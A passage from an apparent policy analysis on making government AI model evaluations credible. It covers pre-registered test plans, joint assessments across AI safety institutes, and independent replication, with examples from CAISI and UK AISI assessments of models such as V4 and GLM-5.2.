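One safeguard is to choose the tests in advance, as CAISI did for V4. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators also approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they get access to the model. The agency should keep the same plan from one assessment to the next unless it explains a change. CAISI reported ARC-AGI-2 results for V4 but not for GLM-5.2, and gave no reason. The omission makes the two assessments harder to compare, and it may have helped GLM-5.2, since V4 had done badly on that test.

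Joint assessments are a second safeguard, because each agency can object to the other's choices. In an early exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, ran tests on two software platforms and compared how differences in method affected the results. But partners can share an interest. The United Kingdom is a close American ally, so its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI may not persuade a sceptic in Beijing. A wider group, such as the network, would help. UK AISI lists nine of the ten members, all but the United States, as participants in the network's third joint exercise, on AI agents.

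Separate replication is stronger evidence, especially when the second assessor uses its own tests. CAISI and AISI both found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at cyberattacks, although AISI found this only on its short tasks. A bias in CAISI's choice of tests could not easily have produced AISI's result. If a finding might lead to a ban or a large fine, the regulator should also seek a replication from a country with no leading AI company. It should also give the developer time to rerun the public tests and reply.
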